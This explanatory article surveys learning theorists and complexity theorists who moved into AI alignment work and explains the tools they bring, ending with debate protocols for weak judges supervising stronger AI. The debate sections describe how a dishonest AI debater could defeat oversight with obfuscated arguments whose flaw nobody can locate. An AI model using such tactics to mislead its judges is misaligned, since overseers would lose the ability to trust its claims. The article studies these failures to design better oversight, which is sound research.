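# Learning theorists and theoretical computer scientists who moved into alignment work

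## What do learning theory, complexity theory and statistical physics train researchers to do?

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems do what people intend, including when people cannot check the result directly. Since the mid-2010s, researchers from learning theory, complexity theory, cryptography and statistical physics have taken alignment jobs at companies, nonprofits, government institutes and universities. Many of the tools they brought are decades older than the systems they now study.

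Anyone who uses an AI system for work beyond their own ability has to trust output that they cannot fully check, and theorists have long studied what a weak party can safely conclude about a strong one. Many plans for safe AI have people, or weaker AI systems, supervise more capable ones. In *Computational Complexity Theory*, part of a research agenda, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) calls for complexity theorists to work out when such schemes succeed, when they provably cannot, and how large their errors can get. A companion document, *Learning Theory*, deals with the problem that a model can score well on its training examples and still act unsafely elsewhere.

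### Learning theory: samples and regret

Learning theorists prove how much data and computation a learner needs to reach a given accuracy. Their best-known kind of result is the PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. *Algorithms and Uncertainty* (Karlin, 2017) explains it with a spam filter. Emails arrive at random from a source, called the distribution D, and each has a correct label, spam or not spam. The learner sees m labelled emails and picks a rule from a fixed set of candidates, the hypothesis class H. The rule's training error, which the learner can measure, is the fraction of those m emails it gets wrong. Its generalisation error, which the user cares about, is the chance that it gets a fresh email from D wrong.

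Suppose H is finite and some rule in it is perfect. Then this many examples suffice:

m = (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

With that much data, and with probability at least 1 − δ, every rule in H that makes no mistake in training has a generalisation error below ε. For example, a class of 2^100 rules is large enough to hold every rule that fits in fewer than 100 bits, and its ln|H| is 69.3. If ε and δ are both 0.01, ln(1/δ) is 4.6 and the formula gives about 7,400 examples, which is very few for a class with more than 10^30 members.

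The proof is short and holds whatever the emails look like. A rule that is wrong on at least 1% of emails gets one random email right with probability at most 0.99, and 7,400 in a row with probability at most 0.99^7400, or about 5 × 10^−33. Even if all 1.3 × 10^30 rules were this inaccurate, their chances of getting all 7,400 right would add up to at most about 0.006, which is within the 1% allowance.

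Under this formula, greater accuracy requires many more examples than greater confidence does. Cutting δ to one in a million raises the requirement only to about 8,300 examples, but cutting ε to one in ten thousand raises it to about 740,000. The assumption of a perfect rule also keeps the requirement low. Without it, Karlin's next theorem requires (1/2ε²) ln(2|H|/δ) examples, about 373,000 here, to ensure that every rule's training error lies within one percentage point of its generalisation error.

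As Karlin notes, the framework assumes nothing about D except that the same D supplies both the training examples and the test. The guarantee depends on that assumption. Suppose one email in 100,000 is an invoice scam, and H contains a rule that passes every invoice scam as safe and labels all other mail correctly. A training set of 7,400 emails has a 93% chance of containing no such scam, so the rule will probably make no errors in training. It also satisfies the guarantee, because its error under D is 0.00001. If scammers then notice the gap and invoice scams become half of all incoming mail, the rule will be wrong half the time. The theorem is still true, but it only covers mail drawn from D, and the mail no longer comes from D. Researchers use the term "distribution shift" for such a difference between the data in training and the data in use.

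Infinitely many functions match any training set but disagree on other inputs, as UK AISI points out, and a large AI model's design and training determine which one it learns. Paul Christiano finished a PhD in learning theory in 2017 and then went to OpenAI to work on alignment, according to an interview by Filan (2021). In his *AMA*, a public question session on the Alignment Forum in spring 2021, he described the problem in terms of goals, saying that machine learning will likely produce systems that are "trying" to do something. Such a system can perform well in training whatever its goal is, and this gets easier as it becomes more capable. Its developers can therefore learn little from good training results about what it will do in a new setting.

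PAC learning happens in one go: collect data, choose a rule, stop. For systems that learn while they act, theorists use regret. In each of T rounds the learner picks an action a_t and suffers a loss ℓ_t(a_t), say between 0 and 1. Its regret is its total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed action in hindsight:

R_T = Σ ℓ_t(a_t) − min_a Σ ℓ_t(a)

A regret bound is an upper limit on R_T. If the limit is √T, then after 10,000 rounds the learner has lost at most 100 more than the best fixed action would have, or 0.01 per round. After a million rounds, the excess is at most 0.001 per round. Many such bounds hold even when an opponent chooses the losses, so unlike PAC guarantees, they don't require a fixed source of data. But if every fixed action does badly, a learner with low regret can do badly too. The bound also applies to the total loss, so one of those 100 units of excess loss may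 come from a round in which the system wipes a hospital's records. UK AISI raises this problem for online training, in which developers keep training a model on data from its use. Online training reduces distribution shift, but it bounds only the average error, so single errors can still occur.

### Complexity theory and cryptography: hard problems and clever opponents

Complexity theorists classify problems by the time, memory or interaction needed to solve them or to check an answer. Clay Mathematics Institute's *P vs NP* gives an example. Four hundred students want rooms in a dormitory with a hundred places, and the dean has listed pairs of students who must not both get in. A computer can check a proposed list of a hundred names in an instant by looking up its 4,950 pairs. Finding an acceptable list from scratch is harder. There are about 10^96 ways to choose a hundred students, more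 than there are atoms in the known universe.

P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. NP is the class of problems whose proposed answers a computer can check in polynomial time. Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin independently asked in 1971 whether the two classes are the same, and the question is still open. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 3 December 2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote that he believes P ≠ NP and expects no proof in his lifetime "by man or machine". Ten days earlier, as Aaronson (2026) reported in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Anthropic and OpenAI had each released its own proof that VP ≠ VNP, the analogous statement for circuits that only add and multiply.

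Without a proof that P ≠ NP, theorists argue for hardness by reduction. They find a quick way to translate every case of problem A into a case of problem B, so a fast method for B would also solve A. If A is hard, B must be too. Fortnow's example of a hard problem is finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other, a group that theorists call a clique. The dormitory problem translates easily into finding a clique. If two students count as friends whenever the dean has not listed them as a forbidden pair, then a valid set of a hundred residents is a clique of a hundred, and a fast method for finding cliques would fill the dormitory. Fortnow counts tens of thousands of problems that reduce to one another in this way, so either all of them have fast algorithms or none does.

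Fu, in *PSPACE*, defines the class PSPACE as the problems that a machine can solve with an amount of memory polynomial in the size of the input, though the running time can be far longer. PSPACE contains NP. A program can try all 10^96 housing lists one after another, for example, and reuse the same memory each time, so it never needs room for much more than one list. Lecture slides from the University of Washington compare NP to solitaire and PSPACE to chess. A solitaire player looks for one sequence of moves that solves a fixed puzzle, and anyone can check the sequence by replaying it. A chess player needs a strategy that works against every reply the opponent could make, through to the end of the game. Nobody knows of a short certificate that would let a colleague check such a strategy in general.

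In *GO is Polynomial-Space Hard*, Lichtenstein and Sipser used a chain of reductions to show that working out who wins from a given Go position, when the board can be any size, is at least as hard as every problem in PSPACE. They started from logical formulas that alternate "there is" with "for every", turned these into a game on a network, redrew the network so that its lines do not cross, and built that network out of Go stones. Debate, an alignment method in which AI systems argue opposite sides before a weaker judge, has the same pattern of move and reply.

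These classes describe the worst case. A problem counts as hard if every fast algorithm fails on some of its instances, and those instances may be rare. If the dean's list is short, for example, an administrator can fill the dormitory quickly. Fortnow grants that P ≠ NP could be true even if existing software works well on the problems people care about.

Cryptographers need problems that are hard on randomly chosen instances, because a code is useless if most of its keys are easy to find. They also define security against all efficient attackers rather than against a list of known attacks. In a standard definition for encryption, an attacker chooses two messages, receives the encrypted form of one of them, and guesses which it was. The scheme is secure if no efficient attacker guesses right noticeably more than half the time. The proof is again a reduction, showing that anyone who could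 win this game could also solve some problem that experts believe to be hard. Security therefore depends on an unproved belief about computation, and Fortnow observes that people's first reaction to P = NP is that it would kill cryptography.

A PAC guarantee falls between these standards. It holds for every source D, so it is worst-case over sources, but it allows mistakes on a fraction ε of inputs. An attacker will look for those inputs, which a random user would seldom meet. For this reason, UK AISI does not accept average-case behaviour as strong assurance for a model that someone may try to force into a rare, unsafe state.

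### Statistical physics: a few averaged quantities

Physicists can describe a box of gas well enough for most purposes by its pressure, temperature and volume, without following each molecule. In *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, Huang and Deng (2026) describe how researchers apply this approach to neural networks. The loss, the measure of error that training reduces, corresponds to energy. The network's parameters, its adjustable numbers, correspond to particles, and the randomness in training acts like a temperature. Huang and Deng emphasise the mindset as much as the equations: look for behaviour that many different systems share, study how quantities change with size, and solve simplified limits while stating where those limits stop being valid.

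In statistical physics, success means making predictions that experiments confirm. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) argues for a "learning mechanics" that describes coarse statistics of training and prioritises accurate average-case predictions over rigorous worst-case bounds. It argues for this partly because older learning theory gave clean guarantees for simple learners but cannot explain why neural networks generalise as well as they do.

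The physicists' approach also has limitations. Huang and Deng warn that early comparisons between neural networks and spin glasses, a kind of disordered magnet, depend on assumptions that nobody has verified for practical networks. Simon and colleagues expect their mechanics to break down in many small, handcrafted or otherwise special cases, and accept this in exchange for a simple picture. That tradeoff seems reasonable for most engineering, but it is more of a problem in alignment because an attacker would handcraft such cases.

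### Working habits

People who train in these fields also learn ways of working, several of which appear in UK AISI's lists of open problems. One is to define a concept before trying to prove anything about it. AISI cites entropy, which made information theory far more tractable, and suspects that intuitive ideas in AI security could benefit from similar formal definitions. Honesty is one candidate. The existing theorems for one form of debate concern correct answers and don't cover questions that have no perfect answer. AISI asks for a formal definition of honesty, weaker than correctness, so that a guarantee could at least cover the model's genuine best guess.

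Cryptographers and complexity theorists also learn to assume an adversary from the start, a habit that average-case physics does not teach. Suppose an AI system supports a claim with ten pieces of evidence that look independent but all come from the same source. AISI treats this as a serious danger because human overseers would become too confident in the claim. A theorist with this training asks how a dishonest system would exploit the overlap, and looks for a method that still works if the system tries.

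Complexity theory also trains researchers to look for impossibility results. Gasarch (2026) gives a classic example in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers one type of question in a single step. P equals NP with some oracles but not with others, so no proof technique that works equally well with every oracle can settle whether P equals NP. Researchers use results like this to decide which approaches to drop. AISI wants similar results for supervision, identifying problems that people would like AI to solve but on which a weak verifier provably cannot guarantee safety, however it questions a stronger system.

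Researchers in all of these fields value the simplest model that keeps what makes a problem hard, such as the finite class in the spam example. Physicists have the Ising model, a grid of tiny magnets that each point up or down. Simon and colleagues compare it to the deep linear network, a neural network without the nonlinear steps that make real ones hard to analyse. UK AISI asks for the simplest toy setting in which a failure outside the training distribution is the most probable outcome. But a simplification can remove the difficulty, and this may not show until someone tries the result on a real system.

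At the 2021 question session, Christiano said he expected learning theory to help alignment more than any other part of theoretical computer science. He also saw value in practising the methods of any area where people design and analyse algorithms, especially where the definitions are fuzzy or the problem begins as an intuition, but he thought the return on effort was much lower. Among those areas he favoured cryptography, online algorithms (which must act before seeing all their input) and algorithmic game theory. His own doctorate may have influenced this ranking.

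Asked about mathematical programmes that include learning-theoretic work on AI agents, Christiano said that he liked proving theorems about well-posed problems but did not expect to apply the kinds of algorithms involved directly to alignment, partly because nobody has an adequate source of reward to plug into them. He hoped that researchers would learn something useful along the way. He put the odds at about even that someone could develop an algorithm that looks, on paper, as if it should just work for aligning powerful systems, and he thought most people around him were more doubtful.

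## Who moved into alignment work, and into what posts?

By late 2026, some of the theorists working on alignment had left university careers for full-time research jobs, others had worked at a company for a year or for part of each week, and one had joined the board of the foundation that controls OpenAI.

Jonah Brown-Cohen studied algorithms and complexity at Berkeley, did a postdoc with the complexity theorist Johan Håstad and became an assistant professor at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden. He then left for a full-time post at Google DeepMind, where he is a research scientist. Simon Marshall went from a PhD in quantum computing at Leiden to the alignment team at UK AISI. Daniel Murfet gave up tenure in pure mathematics to direct research at Timaeus, a nonprofit that applies singular learning theory to alignment. This is a Bayesian theory of learning for models, such as neural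 networks, in which many parameter settings give the same function. In 2026 Murfet, Jesse Hoogland and others from Timaeus founded Resolution with Geoffrey Irving and members of UK AISI's alignment team. Resolution is a nonprofit that aims to combine alignment theory with experiments on a larger scale than earlier nonprofits managed.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small Berkeley nonprofit that Christiano founded, also hires theorists full-time. Two of them, Eric Neyman and Jacob Hilton, have profiles published by MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to safety research with mentors. According to these profiles, Neyman's doctorate at Columbia was in algorithmic Bayesian epistemology, which applies the theory of algorithms to beliefs and forecasts, while Hilton has a doctorate in set theory and worked at OpenAI before ARC. Adam Kalai left OpenAI's Safety Systems team to found the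 Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI) with the cryptographers Shafi Goldwasser and Vinod Vaikuntanathan.

University scientists have also taken up alignment without resigning. Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing theorist at the University of Texas at Austin, spent a two-year leave at OpenAI. He has continued the work at his university with a three-year grant, as he explained in *Theory and AI Alignment*, a talk he later posted on his blog. Boaz Barak is both a Harvard professor and a member of OpenAI's technical staff. Christiano runs ARC, advises the US government and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board.

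These arrangements differ most in how easily people can go back. A mathematician who resigns a tenured post may never get another, while Aaronson could return to his department. Murfet's move is therefore stronger evidence of confidence in the work than a sabbatical would be. But leave and part-time posts bring in people who would never have resigned.

| Person | Background | Earliest safety post listed | Latest post listed |
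|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | PhD in statistical learning theory, Berkeley | OpenAI, leading alignment research, from 2017 | Executive director of ARC; US government adviser; OpenAI Foundation board |
| Scott Aaronson | Quantum complexity theory | OpenAI, on leave, 2022 | Professor at UT Austin with a theory and alignment group |
| Boaz Barak | PhD, Weizmann Institute; complexity theory and cryptography | OpenAI, technical staff | Part-time at Harvard and part-time at OpenAI |
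| Adam Kalai | AI safety and ethics research | OpenAI, Safety Systems team | Co-founder of RESI |
| Shafi Goldwasser | Cryptography | Co-founder of RESI | Same |
| Vinod Vaikuntanathan | Cryptography | Co-founder of RESI | Same |
| Eric Neyman | PhD research in algorithmic Bayesian epistemology, Columbia | ARC, researcher | Same, as of December 2025 (MATS) |
| Jacob Hilton | PhD in set theory, Leeds | OpenAI, including work on human feedback | Researcher at ARC |
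| Jonah Brown-Cohen | PhD at Berkeley; algorithms and complexity theory | Google DeepMind, research scientist | Same, as of December 2025 |
| Simon Marshall | PhD in quantum computing, Leiden | Safety projects through MATS, during his PhD | UK AISI alignment team, as of April 2026 |
| Daniel Murfet | Pure mathematics, with tenure | Timaeus, head of research | Founding team of Resolution |

### Christiano: from online learning to a board seat

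Christiano's job at ARC has been his only mainly theoretical one since his doctorate. As an undergraduate at MIT he worked with Aaronson, and his course project became their joint paper on quantum money. In *OpenAI!*, a blog post of June 2022, Aaronson called Christiano's doctorate a PhD in quantum computing, but Christiano gives the field as statistical learning theory. Christiano's account fits his 2017 Berkeley thesis, which the bibliography dblp lists as *Manipulation-resistant online learning*. Online learning is the setting in which theorists prove regret bounds. The confusion may have arisen because he also published a paper on quantum randomness in 2018 with Umesh Vazirani, who had supervised both him and Aaronson.

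Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. The OpenAI Foundation credits him with foundational work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's outputs and developers train the model to produce the kind people prefer. That work was largely experimental. But in 2018 he, Irving and Dario Amodei wrote the paper that proposed debate, and Aaronson considers him largely responsible for bringing the intuitions of complexity theory into AI safety.

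Paul Christiano left OpenAI at the end of January 2021 and started ARC to work on theory, at first with no other staff. He later became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, which was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *Paul Christiano (Fed)* describes the job as designing and running tests of the most capable AI models, mainly for abilities that matter to national security. He also advised on how to run such tests and reduce the risks they uncover. He was technical lead there and at the institute's successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In 2026 he returned to ARC as executive director and kept an advisory role at CAISI one day a week.

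In September 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls the company OpenAI Group PBC. He serves on the board's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety and security practices across both organisations. He is also a non-voting observer on the company's board.

Christiano explained his decision in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026). He put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three years. He said these numbers expressed his beliefs and did not claim to have a model that produces precise estimates. He did not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, but he believed OpenAI could reduce it significantly if it responded well. He also wrote that he was neither endorsing nor criticising the company's safety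 practices by joining, and that the world should judge AI developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify.

Because of the appointment, Christiano now recuses himself as a CAISI adviser from all model evaluations and from everything related to OpenAI, according to the OpenAI Foundation. Evaluations were the core of the job NIST hired him for. Few people have both his technical background and his experience of government testing, and the government's evaluators have lost that expertise to OpenAI's overseers.

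### Aaronson: a leave that doubled in length

Since about 2005, Aaronson had known the people who worry about AI risk, but he had kept his distance. He told Filan that a science needs either a clear mathematical theory or data, because researchers need an external check for their mistakes. He thought alignment had neither for years. After OpenAI built GPT-3, which writes text, and DALL-E, which makes images, researchers could test safety ideas on working systems, though the theory was still missing.

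He was sceptical when OpenAI approached him because he had studied AI for only a year or two as a graduate student, around 2000, before switching to quantum computing. The terms he described in *OpenAI!* made the offer easier to accept. He would go on leave for one year, work mostly from home in Texas and keep 30% of his time for his quantum computing centre and his students. He was a temporary contractor and received no equity.

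Aaronson arrived without a fixed project. He considered developing a theory of how much a system must learn when a single wrong query could destroy it. He also considered studying how hard it is to compute an explanation of a neural network's output, and how a weaker agent could check a stronger one. His best-known safety work was instead on a hidden statistical watermark for AI-written text.

He also anticipated the objection that OpenAI might want his name more than his research. He admitted that he could not prove otherwise, but the company's researchers had persuaded him by engaging closely with the questions when he met them. He said that people would have to judge him by his work.

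Aaronson's leave at OpenAI, planned for one year, became two. In *Openness on OpenAI*, written in spring 2024, he reported that Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who had recruited and then managed him, had resigned. OpenAI was breaking up their Superalignment team, to which he belonged, and moving its members to other teams. His leave was already due to end that summer. He had found his colleagues serious about safety, though he acknowledged that he had mostly dealt with people who worked on it.

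Aaronson decided to remain an academic. He was open to further sabbaticals and consulting, but he did not want to speak for an organisation, censor himself about his main research problems or sign an agreement not to criticise an employer. A three-year grant from Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy, lets him build a group at UT Austin that applies theoretical computer science to alignment. In late 2025 he was looking for PhD students, as well as postdocs for two-year posts starting in autumn 2026.

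### Barak: two part-time jobs

Boaz Barak took up AI safety after a long academic career. He did a PhD at the Weizmann Institute and a postdoc at the Institute for Advanced Study, then was a tenured associate professor at Princeton, a principal researcher at Microsoft and a professor at Harvard. He has worked on complexity, algorithms, cryptography and quantum computing, and he wrote a graduate textbook on complexity theory with Sanjeev Arora.

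Barak was already on OpenAI's technical staff when he arranged to work part-time for both OpenAI and Harvard from autumn 2025. At OpenAI he works on alignment and safety. At Harvard he took the title of Catalyst Professor and taught a course on AI safety that autumn. This arrangement lets students learn the subject from someone who also works on it at a leading company, which would not be possible for long if he had moved full-time or taken temporary leave.

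But Barak's time is limited. Around the time of the change, he was not looking for students or postdocs to advise on his own, but was open to co-advising some. Aaronson's position at OpenAI ended with his leave, but as a full-time academic he can train researchers who may go on to alignment jobs.

### How people were recruited

Aaronson's recruitment began in the comments section of his blog, where several readers asked what it would take to get him to work on alignment. He treated the question as hypothetical and replied that money mattered less than finding a technical problem, even a small one, that he might be able to solve and had an unusual angle on. Leike saw the exchange and wrote to ask Aaronson whether he was serious.

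When Aaronson began meeting safety researchers, he found them more enthusiastic about complexity theory than he was. They asked him whether famous theorems about interactive proofs, in which a weak verifier questions a powerful but untrusted prover, could help people check a powerful AI. He traced their enthusiasm to Christiano, his former student, and observed that he was now following Christiano, although students usually follow their professors.

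Personal connections also link several other careers. Irving, who wrote the debate paper with Christiano, told Reed, a podcast host at 80,000 Hours, that he had hired Beth Barnes into OpenAI, where she ran debate experiments with human participants. Barnes later worked with Marshall, then a PhD student, on early tests of dangerous abilities in AI models, a project that grew into the evaluation group METR. Marshall went on to study debate at UK AISI, where Irving was chief scientist. Brown-Cohen also wrote a paper on debate with Irving. These links suggest that researchers in this area tend to know one another, though they don't prove that Irving recruited Marshall or Brown-Cohen. When Irving left to start Resolution, Alex Holness-Tofts, Jacob Pfau and others from UK AISI's alignment team left with him.

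Theorists without such contacts can apply through open calls. In late 2025 ARC was offering ten-week visiting posts to people with a strong mathematical background, especially graduate students and postdocs in mathematics, theoretical computer science, machine learning theory or theoretical physics. It planned to make full-time offers to visitors who fitted in well. Ten weeks is long enough for theorists to find out whether the problems suit them, and if not, they can return to their thesis or postdoc.

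Money for these posts has grown quickly. In *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, Resolution invited theorists who see a need to move fast on alignment to apply for research jobs. It offers pay well above nonprofit and academic norms but cannot match the equity that leading AI companies offer. The grant guarantees $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on Resolution's hiring and computing needs. Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only funder so far and also funds Aaronson's group, so a change in its priorities could affect both.

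Resolution aims to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years, but it does not plan to hire people who still need substantial mentoring. A new PhD in complexity theory would therefore have a better chance with ARC's visiting posts or a university group such as Aaronson's. Resolution acknowledges that too few experienced researchers are available to lead new organisations, and that it may worsen the shortage by competing for them.

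### Gaps in the evidence

The first round of UK AISI's Alignment Project, a grant programme, drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, which gives some idea of how many researchers are interested. UK AISI shortlisted 101 proposals and has announced 60 grantees. These figures are weak evidence of career changes, though, because a professor can win a grant for one alignment project without changing jobs or giving up other research, and some applicants were probably working on alignment already.

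Most public information about individual careers comes from the researchers themselves and their employers, who both have more reason to publicise an arrival than a departure. If forty theorists each spend ten weeks at a nonprofit and four stay, its staff page will show four successful moves, and the other thirty-six people may never mention the visit. A reader couldn't tell from the page that only 10% stayed.

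Moves by senior people are also better documented. A foundation issues a press release when it appoints Christiano, and a professor with a popular blog can explain his reasons to thousands of readers. A postdoc who tries alignment for six months, finds no problem that can be solved by proof and goes back to complexity theory may leave no public record. If such cases are common, the careers of well-known people make the move look easier and more productive than it usually is.

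Personal pages also go out of date. Marshall still listed UK AISI's alignment team as his employer in April 2026, but several of the team's members have since left for Resolution, so it is unclear from his page whether he stayed or joined them.

Unusually, Aaronson has publicly described his doubts, the breakup of his team and his return to full-time academic work. But he left OpenAI planning to continue working on alignment, so even he is not an example of someone who tried it and gave it up. More than three years after joining OpenAI, he wrote in *Theory and AI Alignment* that he still had no systematic answer to what theorists can contribute, only a collection of problems on which their perspective had helped or might help.

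## Can interactive proofs help a weak judge supervise a stronger AI?

The interactive proof theorems that OpenAI's safety researchers raised with Aaronson show how a weak verifier can check a powerful prover's claims by questioning it, with only a small probability of accepting a false one. The most famous, IP = PSPACE, dates from 1990. It means that a polynomial-time verifier can check any claim in PSPACE, such as the claim that the first player can win a turn-limited game of Go from a given position.

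The verifier catches lies by asking random questions. The two sides first translate the claim into statements about polynomials. A prover who defends a false claim has to present a false polynomial at some point, and two different polynomials of degree 100 agree on at most 100 inputs. If the verifier tests one input chosen at random from a billion, the false polynomial has at most a one in ten million chance of passing.

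Some machine learning researchers have kept this format in what UK AISI calls prover-verifier games, where the verifier learns to solve tasks by interacting with the prover. Goldwasser and others have worked on models that prove their own outputs correct, and other groups have used similar games to make a model's answers easier to follow. Debate instead adds a second prover, which has an incentive to show where the first is wrong.

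### The 2018 proposal

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training AI systems on a zero-sum game. Two systems see a question and each state an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a person decides which system said the most true and useful things. Developers need the game only for training, and afterwards the system can answer questions without debating.

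Suppose the judge asks where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge sees only the one line of argument that both sides consider decisive, not a full list of each place's advantages. The proposal depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, and Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can settle whether this is true in a given setting.

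The theorem in "AI safety via debate" replaces the human judge with any algorithm that runs in polynomial time. A judge who answers alone can solve the problems in P, and a judge who checks one AI's proposed answer can solve those in NP. Longer debates let the judge decide whether Alice can make a statement such that, for every reply by Bob, she has a further statement, and so on, that wins her the debate. With polynomially many turns and optimal play, the judge can decide any problem in PSPACE. The proof takes a few lines because these alternating formulas are a standard description of PSPACE. Lichtenstein and Sipser started from the same formulas to build their Go positions.

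So debate reaches PSPACE, as interactive proofs do (IP = PSPACE), but by a different and simpler route. Irving and colleagues found it while trying to understand amplification, an alignment method in which a person splits a hard question into easier ones for an AI to answer.

A long sum shows how the judge saves work. Suppose Alice claims that 1,024 numbers add up to 51,300, when the true total is 51,200. She must give a subtotal for each half of the list, and she gives 25,700 and 25,600. The subtotals must add up to her total or the judge will catch her, so at least one of them is false. Bob has added up the list and points to the first half. Alice then gives a subtotal for each half of those 512 numbers, Bob again picks a half with a false subtotal, and after ten rounds they are arguing about one number. Alice says it is 150, but the judge looks it up and finds that it is 50. The judge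 has done ten additions and looked up one number. If Alice had told the truth, all her subtotals would have been right and Bob could not have won.

Irving and colleagues use the same halving to count the prime numbers below 2^n. If n is 200, the judge needs about 200 rounds of simple arithmetic and one test of whether a number is prime. But Bob has to know the right counts to find the lie, and the fastest counting method they cite takes roughly 2^(n/2) steps, or about 10^30 here. The theorem allows this because it sets no limit on the debaters' computing power.

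In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) worked out how little the judge has to read. In their protocol, Alice writes down the value of every gate in a circuit that computes the answer, and Bob names one gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads Bob's pointer and three of Alice's values, which comes to 23 bits for a circuit with a million gates. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a number of bits proportional to log n is enough for every problem that debate can efficiently decide.

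For an input of a million bits, any question whose answer depends on the whole input requires at least 20 queries. They also say that around 20 are enough, however complex the problem, but their upper bound would be about 63 if checking the debate took a circuit of n³ gates. Sixty-three queries is still very little reading, but the result again assumes debaters with unlimited computing power.

The paper could also help complexity theorists prove stronger lower bounds on circuit size. If anyone finds a problem in NP for which the judge must read at least log n + 6 bits, that problem needs circuits of at least 8n gates. The best lower bound known for any such explicit problem is about 5n.

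### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Bob could win the argument about the sum because he could do the addition. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Christiano described what they called the obfuscated arguments problem, which arises when the honest debater has no such method. The problem came out of experiments in which, Irving told Reed, Barnes had people debate physics problems before a judge who did not know the answers. She fixed several flaws in the rules, then found one she could not fix. A dishonest debater would give a long, complicated argument that was false somewhere, and neither side could tell where. The honest debater could only say that there must be a mistake, and the dishonest one could answer that anyone who knew of a mistake would be able to point to it.

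*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with an example from cryptography. Alice claims that x, the product of two large random primes, is prime. Both debaters can run a fast test that shows she is wrong. Alice then divides the numbers between 1 and x into intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor of x. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but to find it he would have to factor x, and the RSA encryption system is secure only because nobody knows a fast way to do that. He can guess, but if Alice splits a claim into three in each of ten rounds and only one of the 59,049 possible final claims is false, he will almost always miss it.

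The judge can't solve this by rejecting every long argument in which nobody finds a flaw, because that would also reject honest arguments that have no flaws, which are often long when the subject is difficult.

### Doubly-efficient debate

One solution is to require Alice to write out her whole argument in steps that a person could judge, and let Bob challenge any step that is wrong. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed protocols of this kind in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. In their protocols, the honest debater can always win with a polynomial number of steps, even if the dishonest one uses exponentially many. This defeats the trick with the intervals, because Alice would need an astronomically long argument to rule out every possible factor one by one.

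The protocols also cover AI systems that behave randomly, a case the 2018 paper left open. Under the original rules, Alice could choose the "random" events in a simulation so that each one looked plausible but the final result was extremely unlikely.

The drawback is the length of the argument. If Alice has written a large piece of software, she must document how and why every part of it works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. The later *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an argument may be short in an AI's own terms but too long for the AI to write out in a form humans can read. Recursive debate was attractive because the debaters only had to spell out the part in dispute.

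### Prover-estimator debate

In their 2025 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues returned to recursion and gave Bob an easier job than finding the flaw in Alice's argument. Alice, the prover, answers the question and breaks her argument into q subclaims. Bob, the estimator, estimates how likely the subclaims are to be true. Alice then picks one subclaim, says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks that subclaim down further. After d rounds they reach a claim that a person can judge directly.

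Alice earns points when she correctly predicts the direction of Bob's error, and Bob loses the same number. In the last round, the human judgement shows how far off he was. In earlier rounds, the score depends on whether his new estimates are consistent with his previous one. The stakes rise from round to round, so Bob can't profit from lying early and telling the truth later. Alice also gets a small reward at the start. The more Bob's first estimate agrees with her answer, the larger this reward is on average.

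Suppose one of Alice's 100 subclaims is false and nobody knows which. Bob gives each a 99% chance of being true. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, in which case Bob's estimate is off by only one percentage point and Alice earns almost nothing.

The main theorem guarantees Alice an expected reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), however much computing power Bob has, if she is honest, can answer all her own subclaims correctly and has a stable argument. It also guarantees that if Alice is sometimes wrong or dishonest, Bob has a strategy that limits her average reward to this amount times the share of questions she answers correctly, plus a small margin η. Brown-Cohen and colleagues then consider an equilibrium in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob plays his best response. They show that if Alice has a stable argument and can answer its subclaims correctly on nearly all questions, the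 share of questions she answers correctly is more than 1 − 5ε, where ε is an error allowance set in advance.

The number ρ measures stability. If each subclaim has at most a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a ρ% chance of being wrong, and this limit scales in proportion for other error rates. A conclusion supported by three true pieces of evidence has a ρ of 1.5 if any two would be enough, and 3 if it needs all three, as in a chain of reasoning. Over ten rounds, an honest Alice can count on a reward of about 0.012 in the first case and 0.000006 in the second. The number of debates needed before training gets a useful signal grows roughly as ρ^d, where d is the number of rounds. For ten rounds, ρ^d is about 58 in the first case and 59,049 in the second. So for a chain of reasoning, the method is no better than letting Bob challenge steps at random.

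This excludes most mathematical proofs, in which every step matters. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could supply computer-checked proofs for the mathematical parts and use debate for claims that depend on many pieces of imperfect evidence.

They used a method from online learning to show that Bob's strategy exists. Bob starts by giving the same probability to every combination of true and false subclaims. If some test that Alice could run distinguishes his probabilities from the truth by at least δ, he adjusts them in the direction the test indicates and repeats the process. This is online gradient descent. Bob loses at least δ in every round in which a test succeeds, while always giving the true answers would incur no loss, so the method's regret bound limits the number of such rounds. The proof allows at most 9 × 2^q/δ² rounds, regardless of the size of Alice's model,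 which is 7,200 if q is 3 and δ is 0.1.

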